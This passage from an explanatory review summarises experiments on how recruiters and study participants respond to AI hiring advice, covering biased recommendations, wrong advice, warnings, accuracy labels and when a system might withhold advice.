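The researchers presented the prototype to 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers in a half-day focus group. The participants discussed it but didn't use it to choose candidates, so the session can't show how the display would change decisions. The researchers left that to later user studies.

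The specialists liked the general idea, but one participant warned that the separate table of uncertain candidates could mislead recruiters, who might see the model's uncertainty as something wrong with the candidate. Candidate B in the example above could end up in that table even though B's own score never changed.

Nair and colleagues suggest showing candidates from both tables together. That would remove the stigma, but recruiters would lose the cue about whom to review more closely. Wording that attributes the uncertainty to the system, such as "The system can't rank this candidate reliably", might keep the cue. Nobody has tested such wording on recruiters, but in the medical experiment on hedged answers, people more often attributed doubt to the AI when it wrote "I'm not sure" than when it wrote "It's not clear".

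The specialists also said that they have little time to make decisions and that they change the requirements as they go, asking the business to clarify what it wants and refining their criteria after talking to candidates. A label calibrated against the original criteria could therefore be out of date before the job is filled. The specialists also described inferring qualities that a CV doesn't state. For example, they may take measurable results as a sign that an applicant thinks in a structured way, a cue that automated systems would probably miss. The specialists expected recruiters to need training to use the tool.

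### Choosing between equally good candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, tested whether people correct racial bias in AI recommendations. The participants were 528 members of the American public from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and they most often reported having a small amount of hiring experience. TechRepublic incorrectly called them recruiters in its headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

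Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose more people from one racial group than the other. Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that had different amounts of bias.

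| Share of AI recommendations favouring White candidates | Choices favouring White candidates, high-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| 0% | 9% | 14% |
| About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 49% | 54% |
| About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |

The 90% in the headline comes from participants who saw an AI recommend only White candidates for high-status jobs. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its preferences almost exactly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor followed them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than without AI.

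The four candidates were about equally good, so participants lost little by using the AI to break a tie, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have chosen a weaker candidate on its recommendation. But if many recruiters break ties with the same biased system, they will discriminate on a large scale. Participants saw only whether the AI recommended interviewing each candidate. A useful confidence label would have shown that the candidates were too close to rank.

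Some participants took a test of their automatic associations between race and social status before choosing candidates. The paper reports that this increased selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### Professionals who distrusted the algorithm but followed it

Advice can influence professionals who say they distrust it. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, studied 694 people in France who screen job applications at work. About half had done so for at least three years. Each read an advertisement for an HR manager and two short CVs, one of which fitted the job better. Some also saw a recommendation, either from the head of a recruitment agency or from a fictional algorithm that ranked applicants by how well they matched the job. Some recommendations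 favoured the better CV and others the worse one.

Participants rated the algorithm's advice 0.44 points less trustworthy than the human expert's on a nine-point scale. But when the algorithm recommended the worse CV, 55% ranked that CV first, compared with 40% when the expert recommended it and 36% with no advice.

The recruiters' scores for the two CVs show a similar pattern. Without advice, they scored the better CV about 0.5 points higher out of 10. Correct advice from the algorithm barely widened the gap, but wrong advice shifted it by 0.74 points in favor of the worse CV, which put that CV ahead. An employer who only asked these recruiters how much they trusted the algorithm would have underestimated its influence.

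The difference between the algorithm and the expert is less certain than the rankings suggest. The algorithm's wrong advice changed the scores more than the expert's did, but a test of whether the effect of wrong advice depended on its source was not statistically significant. Each person made only one choice. More than a third of those who received no advice preferred the worse CV, so the better candidate may not have been obvious.

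Among people who saw wrong advice from the algorithm, those with more recruiting experience were more likely to follow it. This is a correlation, but it does not support the idea that experienced recruiters will catch the errors on their own.

### What wrong advice costs

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) measured both the benefit of right advice and the harm from wrong advice. In five experiments, people judged whether 16 applicants met the criteria for head of quality management at a car company, and half of the applicants did. Some participants received advice that was right for 75% of the applicants.

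| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy without advice | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 370 students | 68% | 73% | 58% |
| 1b | 242 HR employees | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| 2a | 328 students | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| 2b | 143 students | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| 2c | 320 students | 72% | 77% | 63% |

In experiments 1a and 1b, some participants received advice from an AI and others from a human colleague. The table combines the two groups. The source of the advice did not significantly affect the HR employees' accuracy.

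For those employees, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points and right advice raised it by only 3.2. If a share $a$ of the advice is right, and people respond in the same way at any level of accuracy, advice helps overall only if

$$3.2\,a>12.3\,(1-a)$$

That requires the advice to be right at least 79% of the time. The figure is uncertain because the gain from right advice is small and imprecisely measured. But it helps explain why advice that was right 75% of the time didn't improve the HR employees' accuracy. They were right 68% of the time with or without the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

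Experiments 2a to 2c tested whether explanations would help students spot the wrong advice. Some students saw heatmaps that coloured the words the AI rated as important. Others saw a bar for each criterion, green if the AI rated the applicant as fully meeting it and red otherwise. Neither explanation significantly changed accuracy compared with unexplained advice, even when students had unlimited time. Students who saw the bars with wrong advice were more confident in their decisions than students who received no advice.

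This is a reason for caution about displaying a separate score for each criterion, since the bars did much the same. It doesn't settle whether quotations help, because a heatmap marks words without showing what the AI concluded from them, whereas a quotation attached to "contract drafting: 4 points" gives the recruiter a specific claim to check.

### Warnings, responsibility and one overall score

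Employers could also tell recruiters that the AI makes mistakes. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared this warning with two other measures in a study of 93 people, of whom 90% were full-time students and only ten had any HR experience. They used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister".

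One group received only basic instructions. Another read that similar systems had made errors and that its members should check the relevant information. A third learned that EU data-protection law made them responsible for checking and that they would have to explain their choices.

| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Right applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | Second job |
|---|---|---|---|
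| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning made people check more, but they didn't choose significantly more of the right applicants. They rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions rated theirs. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

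People who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, with correlations of up to 0.49. But more careful people may do both, so making someone open more pages might not improve their choices. The study could also have missed a real benefit. Participants already chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, and with about 31 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly half an applicant or larger.

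*Check the box!* also varied how much the dashboard condensed its assessment. Half the participants saw one overall percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single percentage spent less time on the overview page (for the first job, 106 seconds compared with 181), but they opened as many other pages and chose about as many of the right applicants. The paper recommends condensing the data less to improve decisions, but these results don't support that.

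### Telling recruiters how accurate the AI is

The nearest thing to a test of confidence labels on recruiters is an undated working paper by Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. It starts from a simple model of when a recruiter will bother to check an AI's assessment. A right decision is worth 1, checking costs $C$, and checking always reveals the right answer. If $P$ is the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's signal, the recruiter gains by checking only when

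$$C<P<1-C$$

Suppose $C$ is 0.2. If the AI's signal implies a 75% chance that a candidate is good, the recruiter checks and gets the decision right. If it implies an 85% chance, the recruiter accepts the candidate without checking and is wrong 15% of the time. More precise AI can therefore lead to less accurate decisions. The recruiter still benefits by saving effort, but the employer gets more errors. A "high confidence" label could have the same effect by leading recruiters to stop checking the candidates who receive it.

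To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance website. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and judged the candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI. Others were told that their AI was right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases, depending on their group. Those with the two less accurate AIs were also told that the mistakes were on close calls, but not which candidates those were. The recruiters got feedback on the 12 practice applications they judged first, but not on the other 32.

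| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Accuracy score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| More than 99% | 85% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

These figures are adjusted for differences between the recruiters and exclude 19 who failed an attention check. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which fits the model.

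The paper also concludes that they were more accurate, but that depends on the measure. The shares of right decisions didn't differ significantly (p ≈ 0.5). The conclusion rests on the ten-point score, which also rewards confidence in right decisions and doubt about wrong ones, and the difference there was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). The 53% is also surprisingly low, since two judges who were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors would agree in about 63% of cases.

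Recruiters who used the AI that was 85% accurate were right only 74% of the time, so they must have overruled more right recommendations than wrong ones. An employer would have done better by accepting every recommendation from that AI, although Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes do better with less accurate AI. Even with the nearly perfect AI, recruiters overruled about 15% of the recommendations. They had one accuracy figure for the whole tool, which didn't help them decide which candidates to check. A label on each candidate might help, but this experiment didn't test that.

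### Designing advice around the person who receives it

None of these experiments adapted the advice to how people respond to it, but McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) design recommendations this way in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. A recommendation to hire makes a difference only if someone follows it and hires an applicant they would otherwise have rejected. The value of such recommendations therefore depends on the applicants whose outcomes they change, not on their accuracy for all applicants.

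They tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 members of the public, recruited through Prolific, who could earn a bonus for a right decision. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants and knew which role each one wanted. All applicants for engineering were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. The algorithm was given only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Role and type were equally informative, since using either alone could produce the right decision 76% of the time.

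The table shows the advice for each type. A dash means that the algorithm made no recommendation.

| Advice | A | B | C | D | E | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Most accurate by itself | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Same, but silent on B and C | Reject | – | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Designed for non-engineers | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
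| Same, but silent on B and C | Reject | – | – | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

The most successful advice differs from the most accurate advice only for type E. In the game, 60% of type E applicants are good, so an algorithm working alone should hire them. But the good ones include engineers, whom participants would hire anyway. Fewer than half of the rest are good, so the best advice is to reject type E applicants. Participants usually ignored that advice for engineers and benefited from it for everyone else. If they had followed the advice for every applicant, they would have been right only 72% of the time.

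### When to withhold advice

A system could withhold advice when its confidence is low, so that recruiters have to think for themselves. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest this might help because it avoids misleading people in cases they understand better, and because earlier research found that it can make them rely more on the advice they do receive.

Withholding advice on types B and C had mixed results. It raised accuracy from 76.2% to 78.8% when added to the most accurate advice, but lowered it from 81.6% to 80.1% when added to the advice designed for non-engineers, though that drop could be due to chance. The best-scoring version never withheld advice. The researchers suspect that people do worse with more complicated advice.

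The game also shows why the AI's own uncertainty is a poor guide to when it should withhold advice. Withholding advice makes sense where people decide better alone, and those may not be the cases where the AI is least certain. The most accurate advice was right for 80% of types B and C but only 60% of types A and E, so a system that withheld its least certain advice would have given none on A and E. Yet changing only the advice on type E raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, twice as much as withholding advice on types B and C did.

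McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose learning from people's mistakes. The developer first records which decisions people make without AI, then looks for kinds of applicants where those decisions are often wrong. Let $m$ be the share of decisions that are wrong, and suppose people are $\kappa$ times as likely to accept advice to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If both kinds of error cost the same, that advice helps when the corrected mistakes outweigh the new ones:

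$$\kappa m\ge 1-m \qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ge\frac{1}{1+\kappa}$$

If people can't tell good advice from bad, $\kappa$ is 1 and the system should give advice only where at least half of their decisions are wrong. If they are four times as likely to accept advice when they need it as when they don't, the threshold falls to 20%. Where advice in either direction would help, the system gives the advice with the larger gain.

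In the game, participants without AI were wrong in 43% of the cases where they hired a type A applicant. With $\kappa=1$, the system would give no advice on type A and recommend hiring every other type. With $\kappa$ above about 4, the rule produces exactly the advice that worked best. A developer who assumes that people follow advice blindly will therefore withhold some advice that would have helped.

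Real recruiters are harder to design for than the participants in the game, who could see exactly how role and type determined who was good. The researchers screened out people who didn't understand this. Even so, 376 of the 961 participants who received advice gave at least one wrong answer about how their algorithm worked. The results were stronger among those who answered every question correctly and mostly inconclusive among the rest.

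Recruiters can also infer something about an applicant from a missing recommendation. In the game, no recommendation meant type B or C, and participants could work out that such applicants were usually good. A recruiter who sees a blank beside one name may instead assume that the applicant is weak. The focus group saw the same risk in a separate list of uncertain candidates.

To estimate $m$, an employer could have recruiters judge a sample of CVs without AI and compare their decisions with expert ratings. The employer would also need to show the recruiters AI advice on some CVs to estimate $\kappa$, including advice the experts know is wrong.
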